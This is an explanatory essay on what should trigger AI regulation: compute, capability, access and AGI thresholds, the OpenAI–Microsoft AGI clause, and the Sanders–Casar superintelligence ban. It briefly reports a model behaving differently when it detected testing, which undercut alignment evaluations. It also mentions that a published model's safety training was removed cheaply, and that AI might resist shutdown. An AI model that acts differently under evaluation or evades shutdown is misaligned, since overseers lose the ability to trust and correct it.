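# What should trigger AI rules: AGI, dangerous capabilities or access

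## What a regulatory threshold is made of

A regulatory threshold is a line past which a law, a contract or a company's own policy imposes new duties. Governments draw such lines in most fields. A bank that grows past a certain size gets closer supervision, and a factory that emits more than a certain tonnage needs a permit. Since 2023 governments and AI companies have been drawing lines for advanced AI, and they disagree about where the lines belong. Some people would put them at artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, or at superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds people across nearly all of them. Others would regulate dangerous abilities one at a time, so a model good at breaking into computers would fall under a rule even if it were good at nothing else. Another proposal starts from what a company has connected an AI system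 to and what it lets the system do unsupervised.

California's governor asked a group of academics for advice on AI policy in September 2024. Their response, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), defines a threshold broadly enough to cover all of these. A threshold, in their definition, is a simple decision rule that compares some quantity with a value and gives more regulatory scrutiny to whoever exceeds the value than to whoever does not. Bommasani and colleagues concede that such rules are crude. Most risks rise smoothly while a threshold has a sharp cutoff, and a regulator has to pick something it can measure, even when nobody can measure what it cares about.

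### An example from labour law

The Fair Labor Standards Act sets the US federal minimum wage. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Fact Sheet #14* (2009), it covers the staff of any business that has at least two employees and does at least $500,000 of business a year. The quantity is annual sales, and the set point is $500,000. Covered employers must pay at least $7.25 an hour, pay time and a half beyond forty hours a week, keep records, and obey the limits on employing children. The employer first calculates its sales from its own books, and the department's Wage and Hour Division enforces the law. The federal regulation in FindLaw's *Basis for making computations* requires employers to use the most recent past figures that they practicably can. The pay duties apply only while receipts meet the test, so a shrinking business can stop being covered.

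Every regulatory threshold has five parts: what is measured, the level that triggers the rule, who declares that level crossed, what duty follows, and when the test takes place.

The Act can still apply to a business below the line. It covers hospitals, schools and government agencies whatever their sales. It also protects an employee of a tiny firm whose job regularly involves interstate commerce, and regular phone calls to another state are enough. Bommasani and colleagues cite the same $500,000 as an exemption that spares small businesses from record-keeping. They are right about the sales test, but the exemption is much narrower than this suggests.

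### The five parts in rules for AI

Bommasani and colleagues sort what an AI rule could measure into four families and find a precedent for each. The first is a property of the developer, such as its number of employees; US workplace-safety rules excuse firms of ten people or fewer from keeping certain injury logs. The second is the money or computation used to build the model. The precedent here, a clean-air programme that requires permits above 100 or 250 tons of pollutant a year, is rather loose. The third is the result of testing the model itself, as laboratories test children's products for lead against a limit of 100 parts per million. The fourth is the number of users; the European Union puts extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million users a month.

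A legislator can use more than one measure. Bommasani and colleagues point to the EU AI Act, under which training computation is the default criterion, but the regulator may also weigh benchmark results or the number of business users, and a scientific panel can raise an alert about a model that meets none of the numerical criteria. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes a stricter way of combining measures. It would place a system in one of three tiers on each of four axes (capability, autonomy, the stakes of the field it works in, and its intended use and safety record) and then apply the highest of those tiers, so a good result on one axis could not offset a bad result on another.

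The set point can be more than one number. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites British nuclear regulation, where a risk of death to a member of the public is "unacceptable" above one in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million, with the wide range in between left to judgement. The set point can also be expressed in words. AI companies have mostly written theirs this way, and according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) they have done so ad hoc and with limited justification. The paper's main contribution is a procedure for turning that wording into figures an auditor could check.

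Toh and Jain see three options for who declares that a system has crossed the line. Developers can classify their own systems, which is fast, but nobody independent verifies the result. Regulators can write the line into statute, which carries authority but is slow and coarse. Toh and Jain recommend the third option, in which an independent body certifies each case against published evidence. Self-classification has a poor record in at least one place. Bommasani and colleagues cite a New York AI rule that let companies decide whether it applied to them. The result was widespread "null compliance", in which companies published nothing and outsiders could not tell whether a silent company had broken the rule or concluded that it was exempt.

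The duty can range from filing a form to not building the model at all, and it affects how precise the other parts of the threshold need to be. If crossing the threshold means a few hours of paperwork for a developer, a crude measure that catches too many models does little damage. The same measure would be much harder to defend if it triggered a ban.

When a regulator can apply a threshold depends partly on the quantity it uses, because different quantities become known at different times. Bommasani and colleagues call the point at which a quantity becomes known its determination time. A developer can estimate training computation before training starts, since it has to budget for it. Test results exist only once there is a model to test, and user numbers only after release. Some duties then come too late to be useful, because a developer who learns after deployment that a rule applied cannot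 go back and take more care over the training data.

### Models, systems, agents and AGI

A *model* is the trained network by itself. A *system* is the model together with its tools, memory, permissions and surrounding software. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gives the ChatGPT app as an example of a system and GPT-4, its core engine at the time, as an example of a model. The EU AI Act draws much the same boundary, with a model becoming a system only when somebody adds further components, such as a user interface.

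Most rule-makers have been vaguer than that. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and gathered definitions from governments, standards bodies and other institutions. They found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms, 43 of "AI model", and a good deal of confusion about the boundary between the two. They propose that, for today's neural networks, a model consists of trained parameters and architecture, while a system adds other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs.

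The boundary between model and system helps decide who is responsible for what. In a Chinese case over an app called AlienChat, the court convicted the app's developers of producing obscene material. It held them responsible, rather than the maker of the underlying model, because components they had added caused the model to produce the obscene output. In 2023 the Italian data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data used to train GPT-3.5, then let the service return once OpenAI had added disclosures. Sun and colleagues point out that this remedy changed the system, while the data may have stayed embedded in the model. Their third case is Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, which argued to privacy regulators that its algorithm was a neutral model, separate from its database of faces. Clearview kept operating in most of the United States but not in the EU, Canada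 or Australia, though Sun and colleagues attribute that difference mainly to privacy law.

A threshold has the same problem. When a customer gives a model a company credit card, a figure for the whole system may change that day even though the figure for the model does not, and someone has to notice the change. At present, outsiders often miss such changes. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), developers frequently alter their systems without giving independent assessors early access to the new version.

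An *agent* is a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction, for example by editing files, using websites or handing tasks to other agents. EU law does not define the term, but the European Commission considers agents covered by the existing rules for AI systems and general-purpose models.

Definitions of AGI vary. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it means AI that equals or surpasses people on "all or almost all cognitive tasks". In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026) define it as AI that can do most cognitive work, and reserve superintelligence for AI that can do any cognitive work far beyond human level. A law that used the looser definition of AGI could take effect well before one that used the stricter definition. AGI is also different from *general-purpose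 AI*, which refers to models that people can adapt to a wide variety of tasks. Several models already met that description by the start of 2025.

### The candidate thresholds

An AGI threshold attaches duties, or a ban, to AI that reaches AGI or superintelligence under whatever definition the drafters have chosen.

A compute threshold is based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Koessler and colleagues regard it as a first filter for finding models that deserve a closer look.

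A capability threshold concerns what a model can do in one dangerous domain. The main AI companies track three such domains: cyberattack, biology and the automation of AI research.

An access-based threshold depends on four properties of a system in use. *Reach* is the data, tools, accounts, money, networks and equipment it can use. *Initiation* is which actions it may begin without a person requesting or approving them. *Persistence* is how long it can keep working, remember and hold resources between human checks. *Interruptibility* is whether people can stop it and reverse what it has done, which people can do so, and how fast. Some of this is already considered good practice. Casper and colleagues' ten principles for managing agents include least privilege (giving an agent no more permissions than its task needs), interruptibility and human oversight. An access-based threshold would make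 such properties the trigger for a duty.

Koessler and colleagues also discuss a risk threshold, which directly states how likely and how severe a harm may be. They consider it the most principled kind of threshold, but for now too unreliable to base decisions on alone, because AI risk is hard to estimate. They would use it mainly to help set capability thresholds.

### Two meanings of access

In this debate, "access" can mean either what a system can reach, such as an inbox, a payment account or a laboratory robot, or who can use the system. Toh and Jain write about the second. In their scheme, anyone could download modest models for learning, researchers would register for stronger ones, and only vetted organisations could use the most capable, through a controlled interface.

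An access-based threshold concerns what a system can reach and how freely it can act, whereas availability concerns who may use or download it. A model that anyone may download has access to almost nothing when it runs on a laptop with no network connection, while a system that one bank uses to move money between its own accounts has access to a great deal, though it is closed to the public. Toh and Jain do link access to availability, because a high score on their autonomy scale restricts who may have the system. The scale runs from systems that only answer prompts to systems that can acquire resources or modify their own deployment.

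### Six tests of a good threshold

A candidate threshold should first be judged by how closely it tracks harm. Bommasani and colleagues advise policymakers to start from the rule's purpose, since headcount is a sensible measure for protecting start-ups but a poor one for preventing misuse. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that the danger of military AI depends on capability, intent and context together, so a rule based on computation alone will miss harmful systems that needed little of it and catch large ones that nobody is turning into weapons. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that capability thresholds are also proxies, because they don't state the likelihood or severity of harm. US aviation regulators, by contrast, specify that the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour.

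The more closely a quantity tracks harm, the harder it tends to be to measure and for outsiders to check, which is the second test. Koessler and colleagues describe this trade-off for three quantities. Training computation is easy to measure but a very imperfect proxy for risk. Capability is a better proxy but harder to evaluate. Risk itself is what everyone wants to know, but it is the hardest to estimate. Testing conditions add to the difficulty. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that outside evaluators often get only days with a model and rarely more than a few weeks, that organisations differ over what counts as a dangerous capability, and that the criteria for passing are often unwritten.

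A threshold has to trigger before the step that nobody can undo. For an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, that step is publication, because the developer cannot recall the copies. But triggering early also carries risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma": policymakers who act before there is enough evidence may choose measures that are ineffective or harmful, while those who wait may leave people exposed.

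A threshold should also be hard to game, because people try to manipulate a measure once it is used to regulate them. Koessler and colleagues expect risk thresholds to create an incentive for artificially low risk estimates, and developers can tune models to do well on a benchmark. Unlike the lead paint in a toy, some recent AI models also behave differently when they are tested. Casper and colleagues report that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Claude 4.6 so often stated that it was being tested that Apollo's evaluations could not provide reliable evidence of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend.

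The fifth test is whether the threshold keeps the same meaning over time. The $500,000 threshold in US labour law was the same in 2025 as in 2009, so inflation has brought smaller businesses under the Act without anyone voting for it. The drift is faster in AI because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computation. Bommasani and colleagues want regulators to be able to replace the metric as well as adjust the value. Relative measures drift less visibly. Many developers ask how much risk a new model adds to some baseline, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that if the baseline keeps moving up, each increase can look small while the total risk grows.

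Finally, a threshold should place the duty on the right party. One based on the number of employees would exempt a small developer with an outsized effect, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, and burden a large manufacturer that is only trying AI out. People who modify a model after its release are harder to cover. Researchers cited by Toh and Jain undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a model that Meta had published for download, with less than $200 of computing. A duty that falls only on the original developer would not apply to others who make such changes.

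## AGI as a threshold in contracts, bills and orders

The best-known AGI threshold so far was in Microsoft's contract with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, and for most of the next seven years some of its rights depended on whether OpenAI had built AGI. In September 2026 two members of the US Congress took up the idea in a bill to ban superintelligence, with prison sentences of up to 20 years. Six days later the White House adopted "super intelligence" as its name for AI in general.

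### The OpenAI–Microsoft agreement

When OpenAI announced the 2019 investment, it said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. OpenAI's charter, published in 2018, uses the term AGI for "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the resulting clause through seven years of public statements. The clause's basic effect was that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI.

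The charter's definition works well enough in a mission statement, but a contract has to be more precise. The definition does not specify how much work is "most", which humans are the comparison, or whether a system must already be doing the work or only be able to do it. The companies apparently recognized this and agreed on a financial test in 2023, according to a December 2024 report by The Information, a technology news site, that Willison quotes. OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits that its earliest investors could claim, about $100 billion. In The Decoder's account of the same report, the systems also had to outperform people. OpenAI was losing money at the time and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

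The reported AGI profit test would have been harder to apply than the $500,000 sales test in US labour law because it concerned what systems were able to earn, not past sales. Somebody would have had to forecast the profits, and others could have disputed the forecast. Profit is also an odd measure of intelligence. A company could make $100 billion by selling enough advertising on a mediocre chatbot, while a system that matched people at everything might earn very little if competitors sold the same thing. The test made more sense as a way of protecting investors, since it kept OpenAI from ending Microsoft's rights before OpenAI's technology could pay the early investors back.

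Under the original arrangement, OpenAI alone could decide that it had reached AGI, according to Fortune (2025). Microsoft, which had invested more than $13 billion, reportedly worried that OpenAI would do so prematurely. This was the weakest part of the arrangement, because OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI whatever definition the contract used.

The two companies changed this on 28 October 2025. Under the terms that OpenAI (2025) published, an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. The panel could therefore block a premature claim, but nothing in the published terms let Microsoft or the panel start the process if OpenAI made no declaration.

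The new terms also reduced what depended on the answer. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would run through 2032 whether or not AGI arrived, and would include models built after it. Three things still turned on AGI:

- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and the exclusive position of its Azure cloud service as the host for OpenAI's programming interface, would last until AGI.
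- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.

Another provision used compute thresholds. Microsoft gained the right to pursue AGI alone or with other partners, but if it used OpenAI's intellectual property to do so before anyone had declared AGI, its models would be subject to those thresholds. The companies described them as much larger than the systems then used to train leading models, but the published terms don't give the figures. Microsoft's engineers could check a compute limit before starting a training run, whereas a panel could hardly judge whether a model that had not yet been built was AGI.

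In February 2026, after OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved were unchanged. The statement did not give the definition, so outsiders knew that a threshold existed and who would decide whether it had been met, but not what it was.

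Two months later, on 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced an amendment that replaced the AGI threshold with dates. Microsoft keeps its licence to models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI keeps paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, at the same percentage but up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft stops paying a revenue share to OpenAI, and OpenAI may sell all its products through any cloud provider. The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison interprets the phrase about technology progress as ending the AGI clause, and notes that The Verge, a technology news site, reached the same conclusion.

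The contract's provision for an expert panel lasted six months. Two well-advised companies chose fixed dates over a panel of experts because they wanted certainty about money. Their stated wish for "greater predictability" suggests that AGI may be unworkable as a contractual trigger. But OpenAI also had a commercial reason to renegotiate, because it wanted to sell through other clouds, and Microsoft may simply have traded exclusivity for guaranteed payments.

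On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released a model called Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Under the October terms, a formal declaration that Astra was AGI would have sent the question to the panel and put the rest of Microsoft's revenue share at risk. The April terms had already removed that risk.

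### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

On the day of Astra's release, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence. He and Representative Greg Casar introduced it on 23 September as the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate). The bill contains three thresholds, which commentary often treats as one.

| Part of the bill | What triggers it | What follows |
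|---|---|---|
| Ban on superintelligence | A system exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity | Nobody may build or deploy it |
| Ban on precursors | A system shows any one of six listed traits | Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy it, even internally |
| Pause on advanced AI | Training took 10^25 or more arithmetic operations | Development stops until a new federal department is running and has made rules; companies then need a charter |

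The first definition changed during September. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, published with the announcement, covered systems that "match or exceed" people's cognitive abilities in a wide range of tasks. This is close to what most writers call AGI, and if Brockman was right about Astra, the definition covered a product that went on sale the same day. The bill as introduced is narrower. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, a system has to beat human performance in most domains or tasks. That is still a lower bar than the usual definition of superintelligence, which requires "nearly all". A system that was better than people at 60 per cent of tasks and very bad at the rest would be superintelligent under the bill but would fall short of AGI under many definitions.

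The other limb covers systems able, in the sponsors' summary, to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", including by overthrowing or "undermining" the US government. Breadth is irrelevant here, so a narrow system could meet the test if its one skill were dangerous enough. Nobody can run the test directly. An evaluator would have to infer the answer from lesser skills, such as breaking into networks or manipulating people, and would need a theory of how those skills add up. "Undermining" a government is also much easier than disempowering humanity, and many people have done it without AI.

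The summary's first criterion also included systems that "can easily be modified" to reach the human level. This makes some sense because developers often improve a model after training by adding tools or memory. But it also means that a developer would have to anticipate what other people might add.

The precursor ban goes further. The bill defines a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The six on its list include:

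- the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development
- getting around restrictions to hack into computers
- giving "uplift", or material help, to the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceiving humans
- modifying its own functions.

Individuals who violate the bans or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years. The sponsors' summary also lists a "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolving a company or taking away its right to do business. Criminal liability covers reckless as well as intentional violations.

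A new Department of Artificial Intelligence, advised by a board of experts, would largely decide who has crossed these lines. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that companies would submit their plans to the department before development and seek its approval before public release. The department would also monitor systems for dangerous capabilities, supervise the removal of those capabilities, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence it found. The pause would begin at once, before the department existed, and would end only when the department was fully staffed and had set its rules. Congress could therefore prolong the pause, intentionally or not, by declining to fund the department.

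### Whether the bill already covers today's models

The most detailed objection comes from Del Schlangen, who wrote about the bill in the libertarian magazine Reason in November 2026. Schlangen cites the sponsors' press release, which said that current models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the list of precursors, and either one is enough to trigger the ban. If the press release is accurate, the leading laboratories would be breaking the law as soon as the ban took effect.

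Whether the bill applies depends partly on what counts as "greatly" accelerating research. In early November, the evaluation organisation METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the acceleration came from using AI in research and development. The Reason article accepts that people could argue over whether a doubling qualifies. But the bill also covers systems that can "automate" research, and the sponsors have already conceded the point on that criterion. The article also objects that the bill punishes systems for what they could do, whether or not they have done any harm.

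Other items on the list may be even easier to meet. Almost any chatbot can write a convincing lie for a novelist, so a ban on the *capacity* to deceive would cover models that rarely or never deceive their users. An agent that rewrites its own instructions between tasks is arguably modifying its own functions. The bill's drafters presumably meant something more alarming, but a prosecutor would apply the text as written.

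The sponsors' remarks suggest that the bill's breadth is deliberate. In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), Sanders asks whether anyone really wants to develop something that could act independently of human control once it became smarter than people. Roll Call reported his argument that if the industry's leaders admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced. Casar added that letting companies set safety commitments by their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". On this view, the warning signs in present models are the reason for the bill rather than a problem for it. A ban that waited until a system was undoubtedly superintelligent would also come too late if that system could resist being shut down.

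This reasoning supports the pause better than it supports the precursor ban. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and spoke warmly of medical breakthroughs. But under a literal reading of the bill, a company could wait out the pause, obtain a charter, and still commit a crime if its model had one of the six traits. The department can supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which solves this problem for some traits, but it is hard to see how anyone would remove the ability to help with AI research from a model that writes good software.

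Some people who worry about advanced AI have stopped short of backing the bill for related reasons. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for years, and wants an AI agency. But he considers a permanent and unilateral ban excessive. He was responding to the broader wording of 3 September. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors but asked for "a more measured approach". Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind. Cappelletti thinks the bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. In November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI. The existing bill mentions recursive self-improvement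 once and does not define it.

### Precursors and exact limits

A 2019 proposal had already recommended regulating precursors because AGI itself is so hard to define. A regulator who cannot define AGI may still be able to identify the abilities a system would probably need to reach it, and can test for those one at a time. In the UK, ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* would prohibit the development of superintelligent AI and would "monitor and restrict" its precursors, a milder approach to them than the American ban. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the bill to Parliament as a private member's bill, a type that very rarely becomes law.

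Listing precursors reduces the problem of definition but does not remove it. The phrase "could lead to superintelligence" still requires some idea of what superintelligence is. Each trait also needs a threshold. A search engine gives some help to a person designing a weapon, so a rule about uplift has to specify how much help is too much and what baseline to measure it against.

How exact those levels need to be depends on the penalty. The sponsors liken their prison terms to the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The most successful limits in nuclear arms agreements apply to things that inspectors can count or measure. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. New START, which limited American and Russian arsenals from 2011 to 2026, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads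 and counted every heavy bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry. Both governments knew that the bomber rule was inaccurate, but it was useful because it gave them the same total.

A number is not enough if the parties measure it differently. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 banned underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons. In the 1980s the United States said the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the limit, but many seismologists thought the American method of estimating the size of explosions from a distance gave figures that were too high. The treaty entered into force only in 1990, after the two governments agreed on ways to measure tests on site. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which has never entered into force, contains no figure. It bans all nuclear explosions without defining the term, and the United States has since accused Russia of very small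 tests that the American reading of the treaty prohibits.

A ban on systems that exceed human performance "in most domains" falls well short of this standard. It has no agreed list of domains, no agreed way to measure performance in each, and no rule for combining the results. The Sanders–Casar bill's closest equivalent to a limit in kilotons is its figure of 10^25 operations, but that applies only to the temporary pause, and the permanent bans rely on verbal definitions without a clear number.

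Exact limits have drawbacks too. Russia tested one missile, the RS-26, at slightly more than 5,500 kilometres, which let it count as an intercontinental weapon outside the 1987 treaty, although many Western analysts suspected that it was really meant for targets at shorter range. An AI developer could similarly stop just short of a numerical limit. Criminal law also works with many terms that nobody can measure, such as "reckless", and the new department could fill in details after the bill passed. But vagueness matters more when the penalty is 20 years in prison. US courts can strike down a criminal statute if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, and an engineer needs to know before a training run whether the result will be illegal.

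### The "super intelligence" order

President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that he would call AI "superintelligence" because "artificial" made it sound fake. He also said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call. On 29 September, the White House (2026) issued an executive order titled *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*.

The order changes the name of AI but keeps its existing legal definition. Federal orders have usually taken that definition from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. It covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives that people set, which includes spam filters. The renaming supplies none of the five parts of a threshold. For example, it sets no level of ability, makes nobody responsible for certifying that a system has reached one, and attaches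 no new duty to the name.

The order could still affect laws that do have thresholds. The Sanders–Casar bill would supply its own definition, so renaming AI would not by itself bring spam filters under a criminal ban. But a voter who hears that Congress may outlaw superintelligence, and that the government uses superintelligence to sort the post, could reasonably be confused about what the ban is for. The order also called for a statutory definition within 60 days, a period that ended on 28 November 2026, but Congress would have to enact any such definition. If Congress adopted one as broad as the present definition of AI, drafters of later bills would have to choose between a very wide ban and giving the word a different meaning from the one it has elsewhere in federal law.

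### Who gains from declaring or denying AGI

Under the old Microsoft agreement, declaring AGI could end OpenAI's payments and Microsoft's exclusive rights, so OpenAI had a reason to declare it and Microsoft had a reason to deny it. The Sanders–Casar bill would reverse OpenAI's incentive, because a company that announced AGI, or anything close to it, would be offering evidence for its own prosecution. Its lawyers would learn to prevent remarks like Brockman's about Astra. The White House loses nothing by calling the technology superintelligence, and the term fits the president's claim that the United States is winning a race. The same system could therefore be called AGI in a press release, a promising but limited tool in court, and "super intelligence" in a federal document, all on the same evidence.

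The sponsors of a ban also have an interest in describing current models as dangerous, because it makes their bill seem urgent. But the more convincingly they do so, the more plausible it becomes that the bill would outlaw products already in wide use. Their press release described current models this way, and so it became the main evidence against them.

An independent panel helps with some of this, because its members need not share either side's interest. It helps less if only one party can bring a case to it, as in the October 2025 agreement. A criminal ban might also discourage testing, unless the law required the tests or courts treated a failure to run them as reckless in itself. A company charged with recklessness can defend itself by arguing that it did not know what its model could do, and tests for the six precursors would give it that knowledge.

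## Whether AGI can be measured

A court or expert panel deciding whether a system is AGI would need a definition it could apply to evidence. Researchers and companies have proposed dozens of definitions. In a 2025 essay for their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor sorted them into three types and argued that each type has a fatal flaw.

### Effects, inner workings and test results

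Some definitions of AGI depend on AI's effects on the world. OpenAI's charter, for example, defines it in terms of economically valuable work. Narayanan and Kapoor like this focus on impact, but they object that the definition describes the state of the world rather than a property of a system. Whether AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether people let it run large experiments on patients. Narayanan and Kapoor think people shouldn't and won't allow this, so no AI will do that job, however capable it is. Laboratory tests couldn't settle the question in advance either, because nobody can build a convincing replica of every workplace.

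Evidence that arrives only after years of use is too late for a rule meant to prevent accidents, but it might be fine for a rule about retraining workers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, suggests that labour policy can follow observed changes in the economy, but that safety measures should be based on capabilities, which can be dangerous before many people use them.

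Other definitions concern a system's inner workings, such as whether it understands cause and effect, reasons, and picks up new skills as people do. Researchers can't observe most of this directly, so they use behaviour as a proxy. The best-known example is the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. Developers have repeatedly built systems that pass such tests without the humanlike internals the tests were meant to detect. These definitions can also be too strict, because AI that is superhuman at some things and worse than a toddler at others could transform an economy long before it resembled a human mind in every respect.

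The most common definitions rely on test results. For example, a question on the forecasting site Metaculus defines parity between humans and machines by exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor object that developers then optimise for the exam and may build a system that passes it but isn't much use for anything else.

This last flaw seems the least damaging for a legal rule. A regulator can test a particular system before release, and somebody else can repeat the test. The two best-known attempts to make AGI measurable both rely on performance.

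### Levels of AGI

In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed *Levels of AGI*, a scheme that rates AI systems on two scales, performance (how well they do a task compared with people) and generality (how wide a range of tasks they can do). *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) likens the scheme to the standard levels of driving automation.

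*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) summarises the levels. "Competent" AGI performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, "Expert" AGI at the 90th and "Virtuoso" AGI at the 99th, while "Superhuman" AGI outperforms everyone. Morris and colleagues placed the leading chatbots of the time at "Emerging" AGI, the level below "Competent". A system can also score high on performance but low on generality. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, counts as "Virtuoso Narrow AI".

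Morris and colleagues rate autonomy separately from performance and generality, on a scale that runs from a tool that a person fully controls, through consultant, collaborator and expert, to an agent that acts by itself. Greater capability makes more autonomy possible, but whoever deploys the system decides how much to give it. An Expert AGI could be used only to answer questions, while a less capable model runs a company's email unsupervised. A law that used only the performance and generality scales would treat a model the same way whether it was answering questions or running the email.

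Most objections to the scheme concern its measurements. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticise it for treating generality as either "narrow" or "general". Their alternative, described in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), has five degrees based on the number and variety of tasks a system masters. The percentiles are a bigger problem in practice. Finding the 50th percentile of skilled adults at drafting contracts would require testing many lawyers, and most other kinds of work would need similar tests. Google DeepMind's own follow-up, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), concedes that existing tests don't cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. It starts again from a list of the mental abilities that an AGI should match.

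### A score out of 100

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) had already made such a list in *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. Their list comes from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists based on more than a century of test results. The ten abilities are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Each is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

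On this scale GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 27, and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, 7 for reasoning, 3 for speed and 0 for storing long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues call such profiles "jagged". They also warn that developers cover up the gaps. Very long prompts may compensate for a model's inability to form lasting memories, and web searches may compensate for unreliable recall.

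The score has an upper limit that matters for regulation. GPT-5 already had all 10 points for mathematics, so a system that solved one of its great open problems would score no higher. This limit is reasonable in a definition of human-level ability, but it makes the total a poor measure of how far a system exceeds people in any one area. Hendrycks and colleagues treat AI that could engineer a pandemic and AI that could wage cyberwar as categories separate from AGI, and either may arrive before or after it.

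Grading also depends partly on judgement. Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks and give examples instead of publishing a fixed exam, which makes it harder for developers to train for the answers. But they accept that different people may reach different totals. They leave readers to decide whether a grader was reasonable, whereas a regulator would have to decide that itself.

A lawmaker would then have to choose the score at which the rules apply. A score of 100 requires full marks in everything, so a developer could stay below it by leaving out the ability to follow a musical beat, which is worth one point. With any lower threshold, the lawmaker would have to decide how far strengths in some areas can make up for weaknesses in others.

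Suppose a system scores 100 per cent on nine of the abilities and 10 per cent on the tenth. Its arithmetic mean is (9 × 100 + 10) ÷ 10, or 91. Its geometric mean, the tenth root of all ten scores multiplied together, is about 79, and its minimum is 10. If a law set the threshold for AGI at 90, the system would qualify by the arithmetic mean but not by the other two measures.

| Scoring rule | Nine abilities at 100, one at 10 | All ten at 85 | GPT-5 |
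|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 91 | 85 | 58 |
| Geometric mean | 79 | 85 | 16 |
| Harmonic mean | 53 | 85 | 0 |
| Minimum | 10 | 85 | 0 |

The three means for GPT-5 come from *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025), which used an earlier version of the scores with a total of 58. Fourati argues that an arithmetic mean lets a very high score in one area hide a complete lack of ability in another, although human abilities depend on each other. Hendrycks and colleagues agree that the total can mislead. For example, a system could score 90 points with no long-term memory, which would leave it with a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the whole profile of scores.

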